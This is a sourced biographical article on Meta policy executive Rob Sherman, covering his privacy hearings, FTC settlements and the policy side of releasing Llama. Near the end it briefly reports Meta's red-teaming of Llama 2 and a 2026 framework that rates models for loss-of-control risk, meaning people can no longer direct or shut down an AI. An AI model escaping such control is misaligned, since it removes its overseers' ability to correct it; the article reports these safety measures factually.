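# Rob Sherman's career: privacy lawyer to Meta vice president of policy

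## Legal training, law practice and the move to Facebook

Rob Sherman is an American lawyer who has worked since 2012 for Meta, the company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. He is a vice president and the deputy chief privacy officer for policy, a role that involves dealing with lawmakers, regulators and outside experts on how Meta uses personal data. Before joining Meta, he spent seven years at the law firm Covington & Burling, where he worked on media regulation and online privacy and represented broadcasters, publishers and internet companies. His work at Meta later expanded from privacy to artificial intelligence. By his own account, he led the policy side of releasing Meta's Llama models, one of the largest releases of open-weight AI models. He has also argued for open models before the UK Parliament.

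Llama is a family of language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to write and answer questions. Meta launched it in February 2023 (Nolan, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, 2026). The models have open weights, which means that Meta publishes the trained numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who accepts the licence can download, run and modify the model. Meta calls this "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of the term, disagrees. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Initiative objects that Llama's licence restricts who may use the models and for what purposes, and that some later versions exclude people in the European Union. Hays, in *The debate over open versus closed AI models is ‘ridiculous’* (2024), agreed that Llama fell outside the Initiative's definition but still counted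 it among the most powerful models that the public could freely download.

Meta has not always released its models openly. In April 2026 it kept its new Muse Spark model closed, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described as a pivot from the earlier strategy. By October it had returned to open release, publishing the weights of an 816-billion-parameter version with *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

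Most of the detail about Sherman's early career comes from Sherman himself. Stackforce's *Rob Sherman* is a recruitment site's automated copy of his professional profile from spring 2026. It needs some care because the site labels him "CEO", which matches none of the jobs it lists. Conference biographies overlap with the profile, but several of them share whole sentences, so their agreement with one another adds little evidence.

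### Education

Sherman earned a bachelor's degree in human-computer interaction at the University of Maryland and then a law degree at the University of Michigan. Human-computer interaction is the study of how people use computers and how to design systems that suit them. *Rob Sherman*, a speaker biography from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, lists both degrees. The profile adds the years, 1998 to 2001 at Maryland and 2002 to 2004 at Michigan.

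In the profile Sherman calls this an unusual background for a policy executive. He writes that he learned how people experience technology before he learned how to regulate it, and that rules protect nobody if they ignore how products work in practice. He was explaining a student choice from mid-career, and his argument also suits a technology company because it favours people who know the product from the inside. But the subject did prove relevant, since much of the privacy law he later dealt with concerns what a notice looks like, where a setting is placed and whether users understand what it does.

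### Covington & Burling, 2005 to 2012

According to the profile, Sherman was a technology and media attorney at Covington from April 2005 to March 2012. He lists The Washington Post, Newsweek, The New York Times, Hulu, Microsoft and Facebook among his clients. *Rob Sherman*, a biography from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, lists his practice areas as privacy, data security, electronic marketing and communications, and digital content. It also says that Chambers USA, a directory that ranks lawyers, recognised him as a leading media regulatory lawyer.

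Much of Sherman's media work was before the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters and regulates parts of the cable business. He says he was on the team that challenged regulation of broadcast content on behalf of CBS's affiliated stations. He also represented the National Press Photographers Association, and he represented the National Football League and Tennis Channel against cable companies.

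In this kind of practice, a client complains to an agency, or the agency proposes a rule, and lawyers on each side file evidence and legal argument in a written record. Commissioners, rather than a jury, then vote, and the losing side can ask a federal appeals court whether the record supports the decision. Tennis Channel's dispute with Comcast, the cable operator, went through this whole process and then repeated part of it.

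Tennis Channel complained that Comcast gave better treatment to two sports channels it owned, Golf Channel and Versus. The complaint relied on Section 616 of the Communications Act, which bars a cable company from favouring its own channels when it decides where to place channels in its packages. A channel in a package that fewer people buy reaches fewer homes. The commissioners agreed with Tennis Channel, with two dissenting, and adopted the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2012) on 16 July 2012. They told Comcast to carry Tennis Channel to as many subscribers as Golf Channel, but declined to order a neighbouring channel number. No independent network had won under Section 616 in the two decades since Congress passed it, according to Inside Global Tech's *Cable Operators Challenge FCC on Program Carriage Decision and Rule Changes* (2012).

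Three appeals judges unanimously overturned Tennis Channel's victory, ruling that the FCC had not found adequate evidence of discrimination, according to Next TV's trade-press report *Court*. Comcast had argued that it turned down Tennis Channel's proposal on purely financial grounds, and the judges saw nothing in the record to refute that. The case returned to the FCC, which decided for Comcast and refused to reopen the proceedings. Tennis Channel challenged that refusal and lost, as Justia's *The Tennis Channel, Inc. v. FCC* (2016) relates. The complaint failed because of a gap in the evidence about Comcast's business reasons, not because the statute had changed. Finding and filing such evidence is a large part of what regulatory lawyers do.

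Covington's own blog, Inside Global Tech, confirms that the firm represented Tennis Channel, but the profile is the only source for Sherman being on the team. He left before the commissioners voted, so the win and its reversal are weak evidence of the quality of his work.

Sherman says that when he worked on the online side of the practice, lawmakers were still writing the rules, so lawyers argued from first principles instead of precedent. This is partly fair, but the field already had some legislation and experienced lawyers. Erin Egan, a Covington partner, had helped draft the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a US law on the collection of children's data, and had then built a practice at the firm around federal and state legislation on personal data. Schiff writes in *Protecting Facebook Privacy*, a profile of Egan from the university where she studied law, that Facebook became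 her client late in the year before she left the firm, or around the end of 2010. If Sherman's work for Facebook was part of the same engagement, it began only in his last year or so at Covington.

### The hire of spring 2012

Egan moved to Facebook first. The company announced her appointment as director of privacy in September 2011, while it faced persistent complaints over privacy, according to *Facebook appoints director of privacy* (2011). She started in the Washington office in mid-October, after 15 years at Covington. On 29 November, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection law, announced a privacy settlement with Facebook. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, promoted Egan the same day.

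Sherman followed Egan to Facebook in April 2012 as manager of privacy and public policy. Adweek's *Facebook hires* described him as a former Covington attorney who had represented the company there. Within about six months, Facebook had hired two lawyers from the same outside firm, both of whom already knew its privacy problems from advising it. It seems likely that Egan recruited Sherman, but this is a guess.

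Sherman joined Facebook about three months before its obligations under an FTC settlement became final. The FTC had opened the proposed settlement to public comment in late 2011 and issued the binding order on 27 July 2012.

### What the first FTC order required

According to the FTC's announcement of the final settlement (2012), the order resolved charges that Facebook had deceived people by telling them they could keep their information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. Facebook settled without admitting that it had broken the law. Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch dissented, partly because he doubted that a settlement with an express denial of liability served the public interest. Three other commissioners voted for the settlement, and one did not take part.

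The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) barred Facebook from misrepresenting what information it collected, how much control users had over it, or what outside companies could access. Before sharing a user's restricted information with a third party in a way that materially exceeded the user's privacy settings, Facebook had to explain what it would share and with whom, state that this exceeded the settings, and get the user's express consent. It could not bury the explanation in a privacy policy, and the explanation had to be "clear and prominent," which the FTC defined by the type, size, location and contrast of the words on the screen.

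Facebook did not need new consent when one user shared material that another user had allowed them to see, as long as the sharing stayed materially within the other user's settings. After a user deleted information, the company had at most 30 days to make sure that third parties could no longer get it from its servers, with exceptions for legal duties and fraud prevention. Copies that other users had posted could stay up.

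The part that affected the company most widely required a "comprehensive privacy program" covering both new and existing products. Facebook had to name the employees responsible, identify foreseeable risks to personal data, set up and test controls against those risks, and adjust the program based on the results. It also had to choose service providers that could protect the data and require them by contract to do so. An independent professional approved by the FTC would assess the program after the first 180 days and then every two years for 20 years, and would certify each time that the controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance.

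That certificate was the main outside check, and it had an obvious weakness. Facebook designed the controls that the assessor had to judge as suited, or not, to the company's size and activities. After the first report, Facebook had to hand over later reports only if the FTC asked. The order would expire in July 2032 unless the government went to court over a violation, which would restart the 20 years. It did so in July 2019, as the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* recounts, and a stricter order followed.

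### Policy on one side, products on the other

Facebook split the resulting work between two new officers. In *Our Commitment to the Facebook Community* (2011), Zuckerberg named Egan chief privacy officer for policy and Michael Richter, until then the company's chief privacy counsel, chief privacy officer for products. Egan was to lead Facebook's part in the public debate and bring the views of regulators, legislators and academics into the company. Richter joined the product organisation to expand and formalise privacy review, the company's pre-launch check of how a new product uses personal data.

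Sherman worked on the policy side, which Egan led. In the profile, he writes that he joined to help establish the privacy programme "from the ground up" and led early policy development on the technical implementation of the FTC order. However, Zuckerberg had already described an existing programme of internal privacy review in November 2011, and had given Richter the job of improving it. The formal programme that the FTC demanded was new, and Sherman may well have worked closely with the product teams, according to his IAPP biography. But the division of labour makes him a contributor on the policy side, and does not support the idea that he built the review process himself. Egan still holds the policy post and leads Meta's global team for privacy and data policy, including legislation on AI, according to Meta's *Erin Egan*.

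### Joining date and later posts

Sherman joined Facebook in 2012, although Silicon Flatirons' *Rob Sherman*, a speaker page from a technology policy centre at the University of Colorado, gives the year as 2014. Metaverse Safety Week's *Rob Sherman* gives 2012 in almost the same words. Sherman testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 18 July 2012, and both the cover of his written *Testimony of Robert Sherman* (2012) and the official printed record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 112-851*, list him as manager, privacy and public policy, at Facebook. The error probably comes from his promotion to deputy chief privacy officer, which the profile dates to February 2014.

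The exact months are less certain than the order of the posts because they come from the profile. A later source, the 2022 Aspen Ideas Festival speaker page *Rob Sherman*, also lists him as vice president.

| Post | Start, according to the profile | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Manager, privacy and public policy | April 2012 | Sherman's Senate testimony confirms the post by July 2012 |
| Deputy chief privacy officer | February 2014 | None for the month; the IAPP biography confirms the post |
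| Vice president, policy, and deputy chief privacy officer | March 2019 | Aspen Ideas Festival lists the vice president title for 2022 |

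## Privacy policy work at Facebook, from face recognition to the 2019 settlement

In his policy role at Facebook, Sherman worked between the company's engineers and officials who wanted to limit what the engineers built. When a product or scandal drew attention, he explained and defended the system to lawmakers and heard their demands. Facebook then added a control, changed a rule or refused. His first public test was over face recognition in July 2012, three months after he joined.

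### How tag suggestions matched faces

A tag on Facebook links a photo to the page of someone in it. Users liked tags but complained about typing a name for every face, so in 2010 the company began to suggest the names. The fullest account of the method comes from the written testimony that Sherman gave to a US Senate subcommittee, together with the follow-up answers in Sherman's *Questions for the Record from U.S. Senator Al Franken* (2012). It worked like this:

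1. People tag someone in several photos.
2. Software works out what those photos have in common and calculates a number from facial features, such as the distance between the eyes, nose and ears. Facebook stores the result in an encrypted file called a template.
3. When a user uploads a new photo, the software compares it with the templates of the friends with whom that user communicates most.
4. If a face looks like a match, Facebook suggests the friend's name, and the user accepts or rejects it.
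5. If the user accepts, Facebook notifies the friend, who can remove the tag. Facebook then stops using that photo for the friend's template.

The software had no template for people nobody had tagged. It checked a photo only against one user's friends, never the whole collection, and this is much easier and less alarming than identifying a stranger.

### The Senate hearing of July 2012

Al Franken, a Minnesota Democrat, chaired the hearing. According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *What Facial Recognition Technology Means for Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2014), he opened by warning that Facebook might have built the world's largest private database of "faceprints", his word for templates, without its users' explicit consent. Sherman argued that Facebook disclosed what it was doing, used only data that people had already provided, matched faces only among friends,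 and let anyone turn the feature off.

Sherman said that Facebook described the feature in its data use policy, help centre, privacy settings and blog. Franken displayed the settings screen and pointed out that the words "facial recognition" appeared neither there nor on the page behind its "Learn More" link. By his count, a user had to go through six screens to find them. Sherman replied that the help centre did use the words, that he had not seen Franken's visual before, and that he doubted the count of six but was not sure. Franken asked whether he was the head of this at Facebook. "I am one of many people who work on privacy at Facebook," Sherman said. Franken had the stronger argument, because a person can hardly make an informed choice about face recognition on a screen that does not mention it.

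Sherman argued that Facebook collected nothing new for tag suggestions, and compared them to the recommendations on Amazon and Netflix, which also make predictions from what customers have already done. The photos and tags were not new, but the template Facebook made from them was new information, a measurement of the face that no user had typed in or uploaded. Jennifer Lynch, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, argued in *Written Testimony of Jennifer Lynch* (2012) that this mattered because people cannot change their faces if someone misuses the data, and cannot take part in society without showing them.

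Sherman's strongest point was that the software matched faces only against a user's friends. He said it could not compare a photo of an unknown person with the full database, and that the templates worked only with Facebook's own software, so neither would be much use to the police. Alessandro Acquisti, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, did not dispute the design but called it self-restraint by the company. He said the software might match only friends now but friends of friends in a few years, and he listed earlier changes to Facebook's settings and defaults that had all led people to disclose more.

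Franken then asked Sherman to promise that Facebook would not share or sell faceprints along with the software needed to use them. Sherman had already told Senator Richard Blumenthal that the company did not share the data with third parties. He would not promise this for the future, saying it was hard to know what Facebook would look like in five or ten years. He pointed instead to the company's internal review of changes and to its contacts with the FTC, the Irish data protection regulator and consumer groups. Franken called this a fair answer and added that it was perhaps a reason for Congress to write the protection into law.

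Turning the feature off stopped the suggestions and deleted the template. Franken wanted it off until a user chose to turn it on, as Google did on its social network. Sherman answered that people had already opted in twice, first by joining Facebook and then by accepting each other as friends. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because someone can want to share holiday photos with a friend without wanting a company to measure their face, and Facebook already left the feature off by default for younger teenagers. Lynch added that Facebook's instructions encouraged users to think about the benefits before opting out, and that it was unclear whether opting out stopped the company from collecting face data later.

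Lynch also estimated that at least 54% of Americans had a Facebook faceprint. That estimate counts all of the company's roughly 170 million active US users. It is probably too high, because Facebook made no template for people without tags, but only Facebook could confirm this.

### From the written answers to the 2021 shutdown

Franken asked for the number in writing after the hearing. Sherman declined to give it, saying Facebook considered it "sensitive and proprietary information", and instead described the encryption and access limits on the database.

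Franken also asked how a feature that was on by default could comply with laws in Illinois and Texas that required consent before a company made a faceprint. Sherman answered that it did not conflict with either law, because all users had agreed to Facebook's terms and confirmed that they had reviewed its data use policy. The passage he quoted from the policy describes scanning and comparing pictures but does not contain the words "facial recognition", which appeared on a linked help page. Franken had shown the same omission on the settings screen. On a third question, about identifying strangers in real time, Sherman said that Facebook had no current plans to do it.

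The consent laws later cost the company about $2 billion in settlements. Facebook users in Illinois brought a class action, and a federal judge approved a $650 million settlement in February 2021. Texas sued separately and settled with Meta for $1.4 billion in 2024. Settlements leave the legal question undecided, so they do not prove Sherman's answer wrong, but the amounts give some reason to doubt that the feature complied.

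By 2018 Facebook had moved towards what Franken wanted, at least in some countries. That April, Sherman told a Canadian parliamentary committee that people in Canada would see a choice between accepting and declining face recognition, in equally prominent boxes. Raj Saini, a Liberal MP, objected that anyone who declined would have to confirm it in a separate settings screen. In 2012 the company had treated the number of people with face templates as a secret. In November 2021, by then renamed Meta, it announced that it would shut the system down and delete the templates of more than a billion people.

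### Cambridge Analytica and the Canadian hearing

Sherman was deputy chief privacy officer when the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, had run a quiz app on Facebook called This Is Your Digital Life. Facebook then let apps collect data about their users' friends as well as the users themselves. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing data to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. Facebook learned of this from The Guardian in 2015, banned the app and demanded that the recipients delete the data, but did not tell the people affected until 2018.

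On 19 April 2018, Sherman testified by video from California to the Canadian House of Commons' Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, alongside Kevin Chan, Facebook's head of public policy in Canada. The committee had wanted Mark Zuckerberg to appear. The transcript is in the committee's *Evidence* (2018).

Sherman said that about 305,000 people worldwide had installed the app and that another 86.3 million were their friends. In Canada, 272 people had installed it, potentially exposing 621,889 others. That is about 280 friends per installer worldwide but almost 2,300 in Canada, probably because most of the Canadians affected were friends of people who had installed the app in other countries.

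Nathaniel Erskine-Smith, a Liberal MP, asked where these 620,000 people had given consent, which PIPEDA, Canada's privacy law for businesses, generally requires. Sherman began with the 272, who had seen a screen listing the information the developer wanted and had clicked to accept. Erskine-Smith interrupted to say that they could not consent for other people. For the friends, Sherman relied on Facebook's data policy, which he said had been "very clear" about how the platform worked. He also said people had been able to choose whether their friends could share their information with apps. He added that Facebook no longer thought this was the right way to run a platform and had changed it in 2014, and Erskine-Smith replied that the old approach was also against the law.

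The MP then asked whether it made sense that the developer of Cow Clicker, a deliberately simple game, could have seen the marital status of a player's friends. Sherman agreed that it did not, and cited a rule against apps collecting more data than they needed. But Facebook only began checking apps for this before launch in 2014. Until then, it had relied largely on developers to follow the rule.

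Sherman conceded that the old design was a bad idea, but not that it was illegal. Canada's privacy commissioner was not persuaded, and found in 2019 that Facebook had failed to get meaningful consent from the friends.

He was less confident when Frank Baylis, another Liberal, asked whether Canadian or American law protected a Canadian on Facebook. Sherman said he might not be the right person to answer, and that the scope of the privacy commissioner's powers was a question for the commissioner. Chan stepped in to say that PIPEDA certainly applied. It was odd for a deputy chief privacy officer to leave the question open. Less than two weeks later, Sherman discussed how Canadian privacy law applies at a public event in Canada, as Geist (2018) recounts in *Facebook Canada’s Hard Questions Series Turns to Privacy*.

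Facebook offered new controls. It would cut off an app's access to a person's data if they hadn't used the app for three months, and limit the basic login to name, profile photo and email address. Developers who wanted more data would have to sign a contract. The company would also investigate every app that had held large amounts of data before 2014. Sherman accepted that Facebook should have been quicker to tell the people affected by Kogan's app. He also admitted that a "small amount" of users' private messages might have been involved, according to BNN's *Facebook executive and ex-Liberal adviser defends his access to Trudeau cabinet*.

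Charlie Angus, a New Democrat, asked Facebook to commit to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's new privacy law, for all Canadian users. Sherman refused, but offered them the same privacy controls and settings. A company can withdraw such settings, unlike a legal right, which a regulator can enforce.

In the profile that Stackforce copied, Sherman writes that he was a "primary witness" in American, British and Canadian hearings while deputy chief privacy officer, between 2014 and 2019. The Canadian hearing matches those dates, although Chan also testified. The Senate hearing was in 2012, before that period. His known British appearances came after he had become a vice president, before the House of Lords in 2023 and a human rights committee in 2026.

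In September 2026, a New Mexico jury in a separate case over Facebook's past privacy claims found 26 of 29 company statements misleading. A judge later imposed a $25 billion penalty, which Meta plans to appeal. Rijo's *Sandberg said 'I don't know' to 6 Facebook app-vetting gaps, video shows* (2026) does not indicate that Sherman was involved.

### What the 2019 settlement changed

The FTC investigated Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica reports and concluded that it had broken the 2012 order. In July 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a much stricter order. The commissioners approved the settlement 3–2.

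Sherman had told Canadian MPs that, because of the 2014 changes, a developer like Kogan could no longer get the same amount of data. The FTC alleged that Facebook kept sharing data with apps used by people's friends until at least June 2018, two months after he testified. Both could be true if most developers had lost access and a few had kept it, but the MPs did not hear about the exceptions. The FTC made its allegation against the company and did not accuse Sherman of misleading anyone.

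The 2019 order kept the outside assessor, who could no longer rely mainly on what managers said. Zuckerberg and designated compliance officers had to certify personally every quarter that the privacy programme met the order's terms, with possible civil and criminal penalties for false certification. An independent board committee took charge of oversight, and only that committee could remove the compliance officers. Facebook also had to get consent for any use of face recognition that went materially beyond what it had previously disclosed.

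The order also set rules for privacy review. Suppose that Meta wants to launch a feature that looks at where a user took a photo and suggests sharing it with friends who were nearby. This is an invented product, but the order would take it through roughly these steps:

1. The product team lists the data it needs, in this case the photo's location and the friends' recent locations, and says how long it will keep them.
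2. Reviewers look for risks. The feature might reveal that a friend was at a clinic, or let a stalker post a photo to find out who was close by.
3. The team proposes safeguards, such as requiring both people to turn the feature on and deleting the location match after a day.
4. Because the feature uses sensitive data in a new way, someone writes a formal statement of the data, the notice to users, the risks and the safeguards. It must also list safeguards that the team considered and rejected, with the reasons.
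5. The reviewers approve the feature, approve it with conditions, or reject it.
6. A compliance officer includes the result in a quarterly report to Zuckerberg and the outside assessor. The FTC can ask for a copy.

The fourth step is probably the most useful. If Facebook had reviewed tag suggestions this way in 2010, someone would have had to explain in writing why turning the feature on for everyone was better than asking users first. But Meta's employees still make the decision, and the FTC does not approve individual products.

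According to a Stackforce profile, Sherman established the "Privacy by Design" framework that put privacy review into engineering work, and after 2019 rebuilt the programme from reactive compliance into company-wide governance. Both claims are too broad. Privacy review predated his time as deputy, and he described it to Franken in 2012 as a "robust privacy process". The new order required much of the rebuilding, and Facebook put Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product, in charge of it. Sherman may have played a large part in either effort, but the profile is the only evidence of how large.

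### The UK human rights hearing

On 25 February 2026, Sherman described a later form of this review to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. He said that before Meta releases a frontier model or makes a change involving AI, staff weigh the benefits against the risks, including risks to human rights, and adopt safeguards. The uncorrected transcript is in the committee's *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

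Peter Swallow, an MP on the committee, raised concerns about anonymous posts, which Facebook allows in some groups. He said a reader could not tell whether such a post came from a neighbour, someone in Russia or a bot. Sherman explained that group administrators decide whether to allow anonymous posts, which help people who want support with a health condition or an emotional problem. Facebook still knows which account is behind each post and can work with the police, but this does not help an ordinary reader judge where a post came from. Sherman could only advise readers to be thoughtful about their sources, and Swallow replied that there was work to do. Sherman agreed to send more information on how Meta detects coordinated fake accounts.

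His position on privacy law had hardly changed since Canada. Meta had built tools to meet the British right of access to personal data and then offered them worldwide, but he saw no point in applying the formalities of the EU's GDPR to people in Britain.

### Encryption, ad explanations and personalisation

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so the company carrying it can't read it or give police a readable copy. Stackforce credits Sherman with having "led" the world's largest deployment. In his own text, Sherman makes the narrower claim that he led policy execution for encryption across WhatsApp and Messenger, under pressure from law enforcement in dozens of jurisdictions. He lists this work under the job he began in March 2019. WhatsApp had finished encrypting its messages in 2016, so his claim better fits Messenger, where Meta made encryption the default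 from late 2023, than WhatsApp's original rollout. Nothing beyond the profile confirms his role in either rollout.

There is more evidence of Sherman's involvement in "Why am I seeing this?", a link that explains why Facebook or Instagram has shown someone an ad or a post. The profile says that he helped conceive and launch it, and calls it an industry first. He has certainly explained it in public for years, but whether he helped invent it is unconfirmed. He told the Canadian committee in 2018 that Facebook gave people the reasons for particular ads, and described the news feed version to the British committee in 2026. However, the profile lists the ad tool under the post he took up in 2019, a year after his Canadian testimony. Google had also been explaining its ads to users since 2011, so the "industry first" claim is doubtful.

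Sherman discussed personalisation in May 2025 with Shane Tews of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that generally favours free markets. In Tews's *How Meta Thinks About Personalization and Privacy* (2025), Sherman argued that personalised feeds give people more choice, because each person sees what interests them instead of everyone seeing the same thing. Follows, clicks, comments and likes all act as signals of those interests. Users can ask why they saw an ad, say that Meta got it wrong, and look through the topics in their ad settings. They can also keep their Instagram and Facebook accounts separate.

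He said that the system does "the heavy lifting" by default, while people who want to can look into the details. He defended tag suggestions in a similar way in 2012, when the feature was on for everyone and people who went looking could find an explanation and controls. Both arguments share a weakness, which is that most people never open the settings.

The published interview, which Tews abridged, was also friendlier than the hearings, and it covered only what people do on Meta's own services. In Canada, Peter Kent, a Conservative MP, had asked Sherman about the rest of the web. Sherman explained that when someone loads a page with a Facebook Like button, their browser contacts Facebook's servers, and Facebook records the visit even if they never click the button. He said that the company used this information partly to support advertising and that people should be able to stop it from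 doing so.

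## How AI became part of the job, and Sherman's part in releasing Llama

Sherman told a House of Lords committee in 2023 that he had worked on AI for nearly all of his roughly 11 years at the company. That is fair if face recognition counts, because the software behind tag suggestions was a form of AI. But language models are a different technology, and Meta didn't release the first Llama until 2023. An undated IAPP biography, which uses the company's old name, Facebook, lists his responsibilities as privacy, security and online trust. The newer ITIF biography adds artificial intelligence and virtual and augmented reality.

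### Why AI went to the privacy office

Privacy regulators were among the first officials with the power to stop a chatbot. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there for about a month.

Some of the text that language models learn from is about identifiable people. Under European law, a company needs a legal basis for using such data, even if anyone can read it online, and must handle requests to correct or delete it. Staff can find and delete a person's record in an ordinary database, but a trained model has no such record, because what it learned about that person is somewhere among billions of numbers. The only sure way to remove it is to retrain the model without the data.

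Meta's privacy office already dealt with these regulators, and the company had a process for checking products before launch. Egan's policy team now works on AI legislation too, according to Meta. In the Stackforce profile, Sherman writes that he brought "privacy and AI risk review" into the development of Quest headsets and Ray-Ban glasses. However, policy and product work are still divided. Protti leads privacy work across the product and engineering teams, according to Meta's *Michel Protti*.

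### How Meta released Llama 2

Meta offered the first Llama only to researchers who applied for access, but someone leaked the weights online within about a week. Llama 2, released in July 2023, was the first version that businesses could use in their own products. Much of the work of releasing it involved policy.

Meta's researchers wrote in their Llama 2 paper that they trained the model on two trillion tokens, or fragments of words, from publicly available sources. They left out data from Meta's own products and tried to remove websites with much personal information about private individuals. A policy office can press for exclusions like these and warn how regulators will react to a particular source, but it doesn't necessarily make the final decision. Authors who sued Meta over copyright obtained an internal memo about LibGen, a library of pirated books. According to the memo, the AI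 team won approval to use LibGen for Llama 3 after staff took the question to "MZ", evidently Mark Zuckerberg. Staff had also warned that press coverage could weaken Meta's position with regulators. In 2025 a judge ruled for Meta on whether training on those authors' books was fair use.

Meta then ran adversarial tests, in which more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and policy, tried to get harmful answers out of the model. Researchers used the failures to improve the model and then repeated the exercise. On the smallest version, successful attacks per tester per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45. Meta held back a 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had enough time to test it. Policy staff can help choose which harms to test for and can recommend a delay, but engineers have to fix the model.

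The licence let almost anyone use Llama 2 for free. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 was released had to ask Meta for permission. This rule affected only a few large rivals and looks more like a commercial decision than a safety measure. The licence's acceptable use policy banned uses such as building weapons, exploiting children and practising medicine without a licence. Policy lawyers have a lot of influence over such rules because they write the prohibitions and exceptions, but they have much less power to enforce them because Meta cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers.

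Meta also issued a Responsible Use Guide for deployers, the companies and people who build products on the model. A deployer following the guide to make a bank's chatbot, for example, would first decide what the chatbot should and shouldn't discuss. It would then train the model further on suitable examples, filter customers' questions and the model's answers, and give customers a way to report mistakes. A policy office can write much of a guide like this. The guide was advice, however, and a deployer could ignore most of it without breaking the licence.

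Meta then published the weights, directly and through partners such as Microsoft. Before a release, a policy office can brief governments, recommend a different date or argue for leaving out a country, but it can do little afterwards. Although Meta can change a chatbot on its own servers overnight, it cannot recall downloaded copies of Llama 2.

### Sherman's claim to the policy framework

In the profile, Sherman writes that he "defined and executed the policy framework" for releasing Llama, including safety benchmarks and release protocols, and that the framework became a reference point for the industry. Some of this is plausible, because someone senior in policy must have dealt with the use rules and the guide, and Meta sent Sherman to answer the Lords' questions about language models in the same year.

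The claim about benchmarks is harder to accept. The Llama 2 researchers relied partly on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and bias that people outside Meta had created. Meta published its own benchmark, CyberSecEval, in December 2023, but the company's security researchers and engineers wrote it. CyberSecEval measures whether a model writes insecure code or helps with cyberattacks. In its response to the UK's AI Safety Summit, Meta (2023) credited its Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) and its Responsible AI team with laying the foundations for releasing Llama. Meta broke up the Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to work on generative AI.

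Other people also argued for Llama much more visibly. Zuckerberg set out the company's case in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs, defended the release of Llama 2 in the press. In November 2024 he announced that US national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, despite the general ban on military uses. Joelle Pineau led FAIR, which built the first Llama, and explained the research side of open release. Sherman could still have run the policy work that supported them, as deputies often do, but the profile is the only evidence that he defined the whole framework.

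Sherman's role in the Llama Impact Grants is also unclear. Meta launched the programme in 2023, with awards of up to $500,000 for socially useful projects that use its models, and in April 2025 it announced more than $1.5 million for ten recipients. Sherman's profile summary says "we" built the programme, while the entry for his current job credits it to him alone. It is safer to describe it as shared work, since nothing else shows who ran it.

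### 300 million downloads

In 2024 Sherman said that people had downloaded Llama models 300 million times. Meta put the number at more than 300 million when it released Llama 3.1 that July, and in March 2025 Zuckerberg announced a billion downloads.

Download counts can overstate how widely Llama was used. A developer may download several sizes of a model, or the same one many times, and automated systems often fetch a new copy whenever they restart. Many people also download a model, try it once and never use it again. The counts can also understate use, because one company can download Llama once and serve millions of customers with it. They are decent evidence that developers were interested in Llama, but they do not show how many products used the model or whether anyone followed the Responsible Use Guide.

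### Privacy law returns

Meta had kept its users' posts out of Llama 2, but in 2024 it prepared to train on public posts by adults in Europe. It planned to rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that allows a company to use personal data without consent if it has a good reason, needs the data, and does not override people's interests and rights. Meta would use Europeans' posts unless they objected through a form, an opt-out approach it had also taken with tag suggestions in 2012.

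noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed complaints in 11 countries. On 14 June 2024 Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU. The following month it said it would not release its coming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. The pause came from a regulator's request, whereas withholding the models was Meta's own choice. That choice also put pressure on European officials, who did not want local companies to fall behind.

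Sherman discussed this dispute with the Financial Times that summer. He said that regulators had wanted time to understand generative AI, and that a gap was opening between the technology available in Europe and elsewhere. He warned that Meta would find it harder to offer its most advanced products where the rules were unclear. He was explaining the company's position, and his comments don't show whether he chose it.

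In September 2024 Meta released Llama 3.2. Its licence gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the image-reading versions, although they could use the text-only versions. The licence for Llama 4, in April 2025, gave them no rights to any of the models, because all were multimodal.

Meta had more success with the training data. In December 2024 the EU's data protection authorities said in a joint opinion that legitimate interests could justify training a model, depending on the case. Meta told Europeans in April 2025 that it would start using their public posts, and a German court refused a consumer group's request to block the plan. Training began in late May and excluded private messages and the accounts of under-18s. Regulators had delayed Meta by almost a year, and Europeans kept a right to object. By contrast, Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's global privacy director,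 told the Australian Senate in 2024 that the company had been using Australian adults' public posts without offering an opt-out.

### What would stop a release now

Privacy law covers only some of the reasons to withhold a model. Meta published its first Frontier AI Framework in February 2025 to address catastrophic risks, after promising at a summit in Seoul to define which risks it would not tolerate. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, the Center for AI Policy welcomed Meta's acknowledgement that some models might be too dangerous to release, but objected that the company had considered only misuse by people.

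The current version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dates from 7 April 2026. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and, for the first time, loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system and cannot regain that ability. Staff describe how a model might help cause a catastrophe, test the model without its safeguards, and give it one of three ratings.

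| Rating | Meaning since April 2026 | Action in 2025 | Action since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to a catastrophe | Release | Deploy |
| High | Deploying the model could substantially contribute to one | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
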